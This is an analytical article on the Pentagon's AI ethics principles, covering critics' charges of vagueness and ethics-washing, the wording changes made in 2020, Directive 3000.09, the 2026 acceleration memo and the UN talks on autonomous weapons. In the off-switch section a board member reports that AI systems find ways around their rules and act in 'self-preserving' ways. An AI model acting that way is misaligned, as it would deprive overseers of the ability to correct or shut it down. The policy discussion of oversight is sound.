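# Criticism of the Defense Innovation Board and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

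## What the board proposed and what the Pentagon adopted

The US Defense Department's AI Ethical Principles are five short statements about how the military should build, test and use artificial intelligence so that it is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers mostly from technology companies and universities, proposed the principles in October 2019. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted a reworded version in February 2020. Critics objected that the principles were vaguely worded, left autonomous weapons legal, bound nobody, and served mainly to improve the department's image.

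### The board and its standing

The Obama administration created the board to help the Pentagon draw on the technology industry's expertise. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board during the ethics study, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook, as Simonite reported in *A Tech Group Suggests Limits for the Pentagon’s Use of AI* (2019). GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* put the membership at 16 technologists.

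In July 2018 the department's leadership asked the board for a set of ethics principles. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, a US group that argues for limits on weapons, attributes the request to Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense. He links it to a revolt by Google employees over their company's military work (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*).

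The Defense Innovation Board was a federal advisory committee. It could study a question, vote on an answer and send that answer to the Defense Department's leaders, but it could not bind anyone. Its report, *AI Principles*, states that the board "does not speak for DoD" and that the department alone would decide what to do with the advice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that the department could accept, modify or reject the advice. Gregg (2019), in *Pentagon advisory board releases principles for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, also reported in the Washington Post that the recommendations were not legally binding. Whether the principles bind anybody depends on what Esper did with them in 2020 and what his successors have done since.

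In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the board to merge with the Defense Science Board, an older advisory committee, to form a new advisory committee called the Science, Technology and Innovation Board (War Department, 2026). The Defense Department has also used the name War Department since 2025. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the dates of a closed three-day meeting in May.

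### The five principles

The board approved its proposal unanimously at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, after a 15-month study, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). The version that took effect is the one in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, which differs from the board's in wording but keeps the same five headings. In plain words:

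- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care with AI, and people remain answerable for how the department develops, deploys and uses it.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias in its AI.
- Traceable: the staff concerned understand how an AI system works, with methods, data sources and design records that others can inspect.
- Reliable: each AI system has a clearly defined use, and the department tests it for safety, security and effectiveness in that use for as long as it is in service.
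- Governable: engineers design AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can switch off a system that misbehaves.

All five principles cover both combat and non-combat uses. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, repeated the point when they were adopted, as Lopez reported in *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* (2020). The board had intended this from the start. Michael McQuade, a member of the board, told reporters that it gave non-combat systems as much attention as combat ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). In the longer supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board predicted that most military systems combining AI and autonomy would have nothing to do with lethal force, citing uses such as maintenance and supply, battlefield medicine, intelligence and disaster relief.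 It also wrote that the use of force requires human deliberation, whereas in personnel decisions, logistics planning or the prediction of repairs, an AI system may either assist or replace human judgment.

The board's definition of AI was just as wide. It covered a variety of information-processing techniques for carrying out a goal-oriented task, from older expert systems, which follow rules that programmers write by hand, to machine learning. This breadth partly explains the vagueness that critics complained of, since a sentence that has to fit both an armed drone and a repair schedule cannot be very specific about either. The board could still have added separate rules for weapons, but it did not.

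The board described the five principles as goals for the department to set itself, not as fixed commands, and cautioned in the supporting document that some principles may override others, depending on the context. It also said that the principles were "designed neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". Several critics wanted principles that would restrict those capabilities.

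### The law and policy already in place

The board started from the view that the department already had a working code of ethics and needed to add to it only where AI raised new questions. Much of that code is the law of war, the international law on armed conflict. For the United States, this law consists of treaties the country has accepted, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customary rules. It is based on five ideas: military necessity, humanity (no needless suffering), proportionality, distinction between armed forces and civilians, and honor.

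Most of these rules apply whatever the technology. The Defense Innovation Board explained that if the military added AI to a weapon, lawyers would review that weapon against the existing requirements, such as the rule that it must not be inherently indiscriminate. The duties also fall on people rather than weapons, so the person using a missile must determine whether its target is lawful. Commanders must not use a weapon that picks its own targets if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and they may have to take further precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or having it shut itself down after a set time. The board's first principle, on human responsibility, restates this position for AI in general, including the many uses that the law of war does not cover.

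The second foundation was Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The whole debate relies on the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as they need no further human input to attack.

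The directive's definition covers such a weapon whether or not it contains AI. The board pointed out that Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two anti-radar drones that the Air Force cancelled in the 1980s, would have met the definition without any AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, a vessel for tracking submarines, can carry AI but has no weapons, so it does not need a review under the directive. The principles would still apply to any AI on board, because they cover AI whether or not it is part of a weapon.

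The directive permits autonomous weapon systems but requires designers to build them so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. Senior officials must also review certain systems before formal development and again before fielding, although Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that particular high-level officials can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. According to the board, nobody can waive the legal review. The board did not change this arrangement, and it borrowed the key word "appropriate" for its first principle.

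### The twelve recommendations

Along with the five principles, the board voted for twelve recommendations for putting them into effect. The recommendations have received far less attention than the principles, but they are the part of the proposal that an auditor can later check, because nearly every one names an office and a task.

| Aim | What the board asked for | Who was to do it |
|---|---|---|
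| Formal policy | Official policy documents to make the principles last | Joint AI Center, advising the secretary |
| Oversight | A senior steering committee; an assessment of how well the department applies the principles | Deputy secretary; Joint AI Center |
| Testing | Better test methods for AI; benchmarks of reliability; research on making results reproducible | Developmental test office; under secretary for research and engineering |
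| Risk management | A classification of AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk | Joint AI Center |
| Skills | AI training from junior personnel to senior leaders; growth of AI engineering as a discipline | Services and commands; research and engineering office with the service laboratories |
| Research and debate | Studies of deterrence and escalation; university research on AI safety; a yearly conference | Policy office and Office of Net Assessment; research and engineering office; Joint AI Center |

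The department had set up the Joint AI Center, which appears in four of the six rows, to speed its adoption of AI. The center was therefore responsible for both promoting the technology and checking that its use was ethical. The steering committee would have provided a second, higher-level check, since it was to report to the deputy secretary and make sure that AI projects were consistent with the principles.

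The recommendation on risk management bore most directly on weapons. The board wanted the department to sort its uses of AI by risk, adopt mature technology quickly where little could go wrong, and apply more scrutiny where the technology was immature or the possible harm greater. This could have turned general principles into different rules for different systems. But none of the twelve recommendations forbids any use of AI, and most concern research, training and procedure.

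Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* said at the time that the recommendations were non-binding but that the Pentagon would probably implement many of them.

### Adoption in February 2020

On 24 February 2020, less than four months after the vote, Deasy announced that Esper had directed him to adopt the principles formally (Navy Times, *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, 2020). Human Rights Watch dates the adoption to 21 February, which is probably the date of Esper's order, but 24 February is the date generally used.

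The department made the Joint AI Center the focal point for carrying out the principles. Its announcement covered the five principles but did not answer the twelve recommendations point by point, so it was easier to tell what the department had endorsed than what it would do. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the centre's director, acknowledged that day that writing the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part was understanding where to apply them (Klare, 2020, *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*). The department's leaders reaffirmed the principles in 2021 (Department of Defense), but Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 did not mention them (Defense One, 2026).

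### Who objected, and to what

Few critics addressed the principles themselves, while many more criticised American policy on autonomous weapons, which predated the principles.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies AI in warfare, belongs to the first group and made two of the four objections. "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project," she told the Associated Press, in a report PBS published as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. Ethics-washing means publishing ethical commitments to improve an image or avoid regulation, without changing conduct. She also found the principles vague, saying the word "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations". Suchman had taken part in the board's consultations.

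*Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, complained that the principles set no restrictions on how the military could use AI in war, despite growing calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It also said the language was ambiguous and gave too little detail on how the principles would apply on the battlefield.

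The remaining objection, close to the charge of "toothless", is that the principles bind no one. Klare put this doubt more carefully, saying the five principles could go a long way toward reducing the risks of military AI if the department fully implemented them. But that would require training everyone involved and getting contractors to comply, and it was largely unknown when or how any of this would happen. This criticism concerns implementation, so it is compatible with approving of the text.

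The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons, often comes up in this debate but was criticising something else. Its organiser Marta Kosmyna spoke at a board hearing in April 2019, months before there was a proposal, and argued that such weapons leave it unclear who would answer for their actions (C4ISRNET, 2019). That October, the Campaign dismissed "guiding principles" as "a form of diplomatic treading water" in a speech to governments at the United Nations (Stop Killer Robots, 2019). Its attack on "unenforceable guidelines" concerned an international summit in Spain (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

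Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign, likewise objected to US policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 review mentions the five principles briefly and without criticism, among the newer department policies that the revised directive reflects. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is much harsher, but it criticizes the January 2026 strategy and the department's refusal to accept limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted on the military use of its products.

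Other arms control advocates submitted their views before the board had written anything. In the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019), the Arms Control Association asked for human control over every AI-equipped weapon "without exception", and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, urged limits on fully autonomous weapons like those on chemical weapons. The board's text can be compared with these requests, but they are not judgments of it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, was encouraging at the same stage. Its *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019) called the board's role in developing principles "a critical next step".

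The two kinds of criticism overlap on the word "appropriate." Human Rights Watch faulted both versions of Directive 3000.09 for never making clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who decides, and Suchman makes nearly the same complaint about the first principle.

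## Vague wording and the absence of a ban on autonomous weapons

The first of the five principles requires Defense Department staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI. PBS published Lucy Suchman's complaint that "appropriate" can mean many things. Depending on what counts as appropriate, an officer could meet the standard by approving every shot or by launching a weapon and leaving it to find its own targets. The principle gives no way to choose between the two and does not name anyone to make the choice.

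The vagueness was deliberate. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the Defense Innovation Board recommended keeping the human-judgment standard of Directive 3000.09, the source of the word "appropriate". It also reproduced a defence of the word that American diplomats had given at a 2016 UN meeting on autonomous weapons. The diplomats acknowledged that some people would find the word too vague, but answered that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. They said the right level depends on what the weapon does, how its operator can control it, how close civilians are, how much conditions may change during its use, the kind of risk involved and the purpose of the mission. Brookings noted that the board accepted this reasoning and did not try to make the guidance more precise.

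The diplomats' list is more useful than the word it was used to defend. A reviewer could use it to ask whether a weapon for the open sea needs as much supervision as one for a city. But the list has no thresholds, and neither the board nor Esper put any of it into the principle. The board also wrote, in its supporting document but not in the principle, that a commander is responsible for using an AI system only if her decision is voluntary, intentional and informed, which takes training and knowledge of how the system behaves.

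### What the department changed

The department reworded all five principles before adopting them. Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's director, attributed most of the differences to lawyers fitting the language to the department and said the result kept the board's "spirit and intent", Navy Times reported. A comparison of the board's and the department's official texts supports him on some changes but not others.

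| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | "should" | "will" | Stronger |
| Responsible | "Human beings" answer for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" answer for development, deployment and use; "care" added | Weaker |
| Equitable | Steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | Steps to "minimize" unintended bias | Weaker verb, wider scope |
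| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand it | Stronger |
| Reliable | Tests of safety, security and "robustness" | Tests of safety, security and "effectiveness" | Probably weaker |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to shut down after "unintended behavior" | Same scope, less clear about who acts |

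Removing "outcomes" is the most serious change. An officer may accept responsibility for using a targeting system, meaning that he followed the procedure, and still deny responsibility for a family it killed by mistake. The board's wording ruled that out. The word may have been cut because lawyers feared it would set a stricter test than the law of war, which judges commanders on what they knew at the time and whether they acted in good faith. Changing "human beings" to "DoD personnel" also narrows the principle, because the board's explanation of responsibility had included vendors and contractors.

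The department's change from "avoid" to "minimize" bias weakens the principle less than it seems to, because both versions promise only "deliberate steps". The Defense Innovation Board had also conceded that every AI system has some bias, because people choose its data and its measures of success. The department's version covers more ground, since it is no longer limited to bias that harms people. The Next Web complained that the department gave no information on how it would reduce bias, but the board's one-sentence principle gave no such information either.

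Dropping "escalatory" did not change the scope of the last principle either, because the board had written "escalatory or other behavior". After the change, however, none of the five principles mentioned escalation. Escalation here means a conflict growing without anyone choosing it, for instance because two automated systems react to each other faster than leaders can step in. The board had suggested safeguards modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. Klare considered the principle especially important to arms control advocates because it concerns preventing escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one.

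"Robustness" usually means a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in its tests, including when an enemy tries to fool it. A system can be effective on a test range without being robust, so replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" probably lowers the standard.

Two of the changes made the principles stronger. The department replaced "should" with "will", which is a firmer commitment. It also replaced the board's "technical experts" with "relevant personnel", which Shanahan said was broader. He was right, because a system that only its engineers understood could have satisfied the board's wording, while the new wording surely includes commanders or operators.

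### The off switch

The board added the words "human or automated" only on the day of its vote. Breaking Defense reported that the draft before the meeting called for AI systems able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehaved. One could read that wording as giving the AI control over its own shutdown.

Danny Hillis, a board member and co-founder of the technology company Applied Invention, wanted the clause to go further. From his experience of building AI systems, he warned that they change their behaviour in ways that designers find very hard to predict, and that they discover "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". He called some of this behaviour "kind of self-preserving" and thought it one of the most dangerous potential aspects of AI (Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep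 rogue AI in check*). The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that six other members joined the discussion of the off switch. Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the board, said afterwards that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". The board amended the clause before it voted.

The amendment achieved less than Hillis's warning might suggest, because an automatic cut-out with no human involved satisfies "human or automated". Michael McQuade, who led the ethics project, told reporters that the wording was neutral about who or what controls the switch. Medin had in mind separate, simpler software or hardware that monitors the AI and blocks prohibited actions. The underlying difficulty was speed. As Brookings described the debate, a switch that only people could use would require weapons slow enough for people to follow, which would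 often defeat the weapons' purpose.

The board also considered requiring that the department be able to disable every AI system completely. It rejected this in a footnote, reasoning that the military already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, so a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". In the same footnote, it called concerns about AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

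Four months later, the department deleted "human or automated", which brought the clause very close to the draft that Hillis had wanted to change. The clause no longer mentions a human, though it still allows a person to shut a system down. Shanahan told reporters that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system.

### Shanahan's defence of broad wording

Shanahan said the principles were intentionally broad because detailed limits might become outdated and restrict soldiers. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said, according to PBS.

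Technical methods can be replaced by better ones, which is a good reason to leave them out of a statement of principles. In 2019 the board recommended "datasheets", standard forms that record where an AI system's training data came from and what that data is suitable for. If the principles had required that form, engineers would have had to keep filling it in even after someone invented a better one.

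Changing technology is a much weaker reason to be vague about who decides to kill than about how to test a system. A rule that a person must approve every attack on a human being does not refer to any particular technology, so it cannot go out of date as a testing method can. The 2016 argument about varying circumstances does apply to such a rule, since the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. But that argument supports different rules for different weapons, which the principles do not contain.

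Shanahan's argument would extend to the decision to kill if machines became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians. A ban based on the errors of early systems could then lead to more deaths. However, many objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on error rates. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told the board that decisions by AI weaken accountability whether or not the AI decides correctly (Lazar, in *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*).

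The department could also revise outdated rules, as it did with Directive 3000.09 in 2023. McQuade refused to call the principles "timeless" and expected discussion of them to continue, Federal News Network reported. The board wanted flexible principles that could lead to more detailed guidelines. Broad principles are easy to defend if precise rules follow, but the directive, which sets the more detailed policy for autonomous weapons, also uses "appropriate" as its standard for human judgment.

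### Why the principles permit autonomous weapons

Breaking Defense concluded in 2019 that the board's text could conceivably allow a "killer robot", provided that the people who designed and commanded it were responsible for any accidents and atrocities. The adopted text leads to the same conclusion. The first principle requires people to exercise judgment, and a commander who understands a weapon and decides to launch it has done so, even if the weapon picks the target an hour later. The reliability principle requires a well-defined use, which could be "attack radar transmitters in this area". The shutdown clause applies to unintended behaviour, but the designers of an autonomous weapon intend it to choose targets.

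Eric Schmidt, the board's chair, seemed to want something stricter. He said there was a line that should not be crossed because doing so would violate the notion of "a human in the loop", which normally means that a system waits for a person's approval before acting. Yet the board's supporting document concedes that humans cannot be in the loop all the time, because of "the scale of interactions, time, and cost". The board did require that a human be responsible in every case.

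Lazar's submission raises a difficulty for that answer. He argued that when an AI system makes a decision, responsibility is spread across the people who designed it, assembled its training data, activated it and had final authority over it. Each person's share also shrinks, because nobody can fully predict what a machine-learning system will do, and people are normally to blame only for what they could foresee. By contrast, when a soldier carries out an order, at least the last person in the chain can be held to account.

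The Defense Innovation Board replied to this kind of worry by describing layers of responsibility. Officials answer for a system's design, purchase and testing, and commanders and operators answer for its use in battle. Afterwards, military justice can deal with individuals, and international law holds the United States responsible as a state. This addresses the spreading of responsibility reasonably well, since each group has its own duties, but it does less about foresight. The board admitted that it may become harder to tell when a system with machine-learned parts is failing or acting outside its intended use. The missing word "outcomes" would have mattered most in such cases, where a weapon killed the wrong people even though everyone did their job properly.

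### The case for a treaty and the board's replies

Campaigners want a rule about the weapons themselves. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the Stop Killer Robots coalition calls for new international law to ensure human control over force. It argues there that autonomous weapons reduce the value of human beings, could reinforce racial discrimination, and pose legal, moral and humanitarian risks. Unlike any set of American principles, a treaty would also bind other countries' armed forces and make it harder for a new secretary of defense to change course.

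When McQuade and Medin presented the principles, their remarks amounted to two reasons for not including a ban, though neither argued directly against a treaty. McQuade said that the board was as concerned with non-combat uses as with combat, and that AI does not change who is responsible: "You definitely can't say 'the machine screwed up, oh well.'" The board's wide remit explains why the principles are general, but not why the board left arms control advocates' main request unanswered after asking for their views.

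Medin argued that the department's engineering process and its reviews after each operation had already made it good at reducing civilian casualties, and he expected the same care with AI. This is a serious answer to the fear of malfunction, and Brookings saw common ground here between a department that wants reliable weapons and critics who fear uncontrolled ones. But the board's supporting document weakens Medin's argument. The board judged traditional testing methods "insufficient" for AI systems that keep learning after deployment, and thought that adequate testing of many AI systems working together "may in fact be impossible".

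Brookings also cited the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The disaster shows that the existing safeguards can fail badly. The example is also awkward for campaigners, because the ship's crew decided to fire. Medin's reply does not address objections to autonomous weapons that apply even when the weapons work perfectly.

### An armed drone that loses its radio link

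Suppose an armed drone is flying towards a truck its operator has chosen when enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The drone's software can recognise and attack other vehicles on its own.

The five principles do not prescribe an automatic response when the drone loses its link. The shutdown clause does not apply, because the lost link is not unintended behaviour by the drone. Subject to the law of war, the drone may destroy the truck and then look for more targets if its designers meant it to carry on alone, the department tested it for that use and a commander judged the arrangement appropriate.

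If the software starts to mistake ambulances for military trucks after the radio link is lost, the clause does apply, but an off switch that works by radio is useless. The board's wording at least referred to automated shutdown, and its supporting document suggested that a system outside its intended conditions might need to request guidance from a human operator or halt. Without the link, it could only halt. The department adopted neither passage in its principles.

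Klare reported that the Arms Control Association had asked the board to require that autonomous systems deactivate automatically if they lose contact with their human operators. A drone that lost contact would then have to abandon its attack, whatever the target. Inspectors could easily test compliance by checking whether a drone deactivates when its link is cut, without having to interpret the word "appropriate". The rule would have a considerable military drawback, since an enemy with a good jammer could disarm every drone in range. It would also have to define deactivation for an aircraft in flight, presumably as making the weapon safe and flying home.

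A rule against choosing new targets would be a middle option. It would let the drone finish its attack on the truck but not attack anything else. Jamming would then be less effective, but the operator could no longer call off the strike if a school bus pulled up beside the truck.

The department had already written a rule of this kind. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets a human operator has selected, and the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required that those on unmanned platforms not select new targets themselves if communications fail. The rule does not cover a drone that the department has approved as an autonomous weapon system. But it is a specific restriction on the use of force, and it was seven years old when Shanahan argued that specific restrictions could become outdated.

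### Where Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks stand

As of December 2026, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 remains the department's policy, and it also applies the five principles to weapons that use AI. It permits autonomous weapon systems, and its standard for human judgment has not changed, but its definitions are under discussion. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need an update rather than an overhaul, because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

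The treaty campaign has centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts particular kinds of arms and whose members decide by consensus. In October 2026, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. Bot Mutiny reported that the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war. Directive 3000.09 and the five principles are such controls.

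Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement halfway through the convention's review conference in Geneva in November (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

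The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Julien Thöni, who chaired it, announced that the 128 states taking part would begin work on the text of an international instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026)). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding its content or whether it will be legally binding.

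Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing". Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield and that delay put civilians at risk. Others have given up on the convention, where one government can block a text that almost a hundred want. The headline of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) includes the demand "We must take the issue elsewhere". Willing states could agree on a treaty in another forum without American consent, but it would not bind the United States unless it joined.

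## Whether the principles bind anyone

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so American practice depends on the law of war and on rules that the Defense Department writes for itself, including the five principles. The principles bind the department's staff, and since 2023 they have bound the people who build and use AI weapons firmly enough that "toothless" is an exaggeration. But no outsider can enforce them, and the department's leaders can rewrite or waive them without asking Congress.

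### From advice to orders

The board could only advise. On 21 February 2020, Secretary of Defense Esper issued a memorandum that made its advice, in the lawyers' wording, an order to everyone below him. Such an order is not a law, and a later secretary can withdraw it with another memorandum.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed a second memorandum on 26 May 2021. She reaffirmed the principles and set six "foundational tenets" for Responsible AI, the programme for putting the principles into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The principles describe what the department's AI should be like. The tenets deal more with how the department organises itself, such as who oversees AI projects and whether anyone monitors systems in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the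 review, said the 2021 memorandum was "not a department instruction", meaning a formal regulation, but "something that the department has signaled that should be implemented", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

In June 2022 the department issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which set out 64 lines of work and assigned each to an office. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had replaced the Joint AI Center, was to lead. The armed services and defence agencies were to do much of the work and find the staff and money themselves. The plan partly answered Klare's complaint that nobody knew when or how the department would apply the principles. But the lines of work mainly involved developing tools, processes and resources, so an office could complete all its tasks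 without giving up any planned use of AI.

### The 2023 clause on weapons

The principles gained more force in January 2023, when Hicks approved the Department of Defense's revised Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive quotes all five principles in full and requires that the design, development, deployment and use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "be consistent with" them and the 2022 Pathway.

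The directive also makes the principles part of the senior review of autonomous weapons. Before a weapon that uses AI enters formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that there are plans to keep it consistent with the principles. Before it is fielded, the vice chairman and two under secretaries must verify that its use will be consistent with them. Commanders have the same duty when they employ the weapon.

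This clause is the best reply to the charge that the principles are voluntary. Programme managers who ignore them risk losing approval for their weapons, and commanders who do so violate a standing regulation. Under the directive, officials also had to write "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the principles. Shanahan's defence of broad wording depended on precise rules like these. For weapons, the directive also restored the robustness requirement that the lawyers had removed in 2020.

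The clause, however, covers only weapon systems, and the directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms. A surveillance drone or a program that screens recruits is subject to the 2020 memorandum but not to the directive.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find targets and rank them for an operator. It is less clear whether the definition includes separate targeting software that combines sensor feeds and recommends targets for many different weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed that people still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions. It argued that the directive should also cover the software that directs them.

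Many weapons covered by the directive do not need senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming objects rather than people. The duty to follow the principles still applies to these weapons, but the three senior officials do not check compliance. Only the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and a waiver does not remove the duty either.

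The clause also did not make the principles more precise. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

A deputy secretary approved the directive, so a later deputy secretary can replace it. The 2023 revision dropped a 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing their radio link. The drafters may have thought the rule unnecessary, since a weapon that selects new targets is not semi-autonomous under the directive's definition. Even so, an ordinary update removed one of the most specific limits in American policy without a vote in Congress.

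### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth's strategy put the principles under more pressure than any earlier document had. The Department of War (2026) issued it as a memo on 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Three of his orders affect the standing of the principles.

Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The five principles are policy, not law, so a lawful use of AI can still violate them. A supplier that signs such a contract cannot refuse a lawful use on the ground that it violates the principles. The department's own staff would still have to follow them.

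Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to "waive non-statutory requirements". The principles, the 2022 Pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all non-statutory, so on a plain reading the board could excuse a project from any of them. That includes the senior review, which only the deputy secretary can waive under the directive.

Finally, Hegseth told the AI office to make all existing AI policy guidance fit the memo. That guidance clearly includes the 2022 Pathway, but it may not include Directive 3000.09, because the directive comes from the department's policy office and covers weapons with and without AI.

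Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth asked for AI models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. These demands have little to do with the five principles, though a model that gives truthful answers is presumably more reliable. His demands for speed conflict more with the reliability principle, which calls for testing throughout a system's life. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate and wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The department could meet these demands and still do the testing, but only with more testers or quicker tests.

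Commentators disagreed about whether the memo ended the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch wrote that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) concluded that the strategy did not explicitly rescind the department's policy on human control, but warned that commanders might read the policy differently or ignore it.

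The text supports Defense One. Hegseth's public memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, the five principles or human judgment, and a memo that does not mention a formal regulation is unlikely to repeal it. The memo has a classified annex, but Hegseth described it as covering special projects to speed up. Later events also support Defense One. In June a department official cited Directive 3000.09 as current policy, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and President Trump ordered an update of the directive. That order would have been odd if Hegseth had already cancelled the directive's central rule.

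Human Rights Watch was wrong about a repeal but had some basis for concern, because the Barrier Removal Board gives the department a way to set the requirement aside for individual projects. Defense One was right about the repeal but described the existing policy as "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department's official also overstated the policy, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase never appeared in department policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision, and the current directive permits autonomous weapons.

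Trump's order, a national security memorandum dated 5 June 2026 and known as NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The update was due in early September, but no new version appears to have been announced. Its drafters can keep, weaken or delete the clause on the five principles. Horowitz told NOTUS he was not very worried, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the department would change its policy before thinking through the consequences, and wrote to Hegseth asking what the update would consider.

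### What the auditors found

The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives the best evidence of what the department did with its own rules. The auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026 at the request of a Senate committee. They examined the whole Responsible AI programme and surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten included the armed services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies.

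*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 Pathway were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after the plan appeared. In February 2026 the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The ten were to include an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

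The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies were supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, such as a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its tasks under the 2022 Pathway. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out what it must do or how often it must meet.

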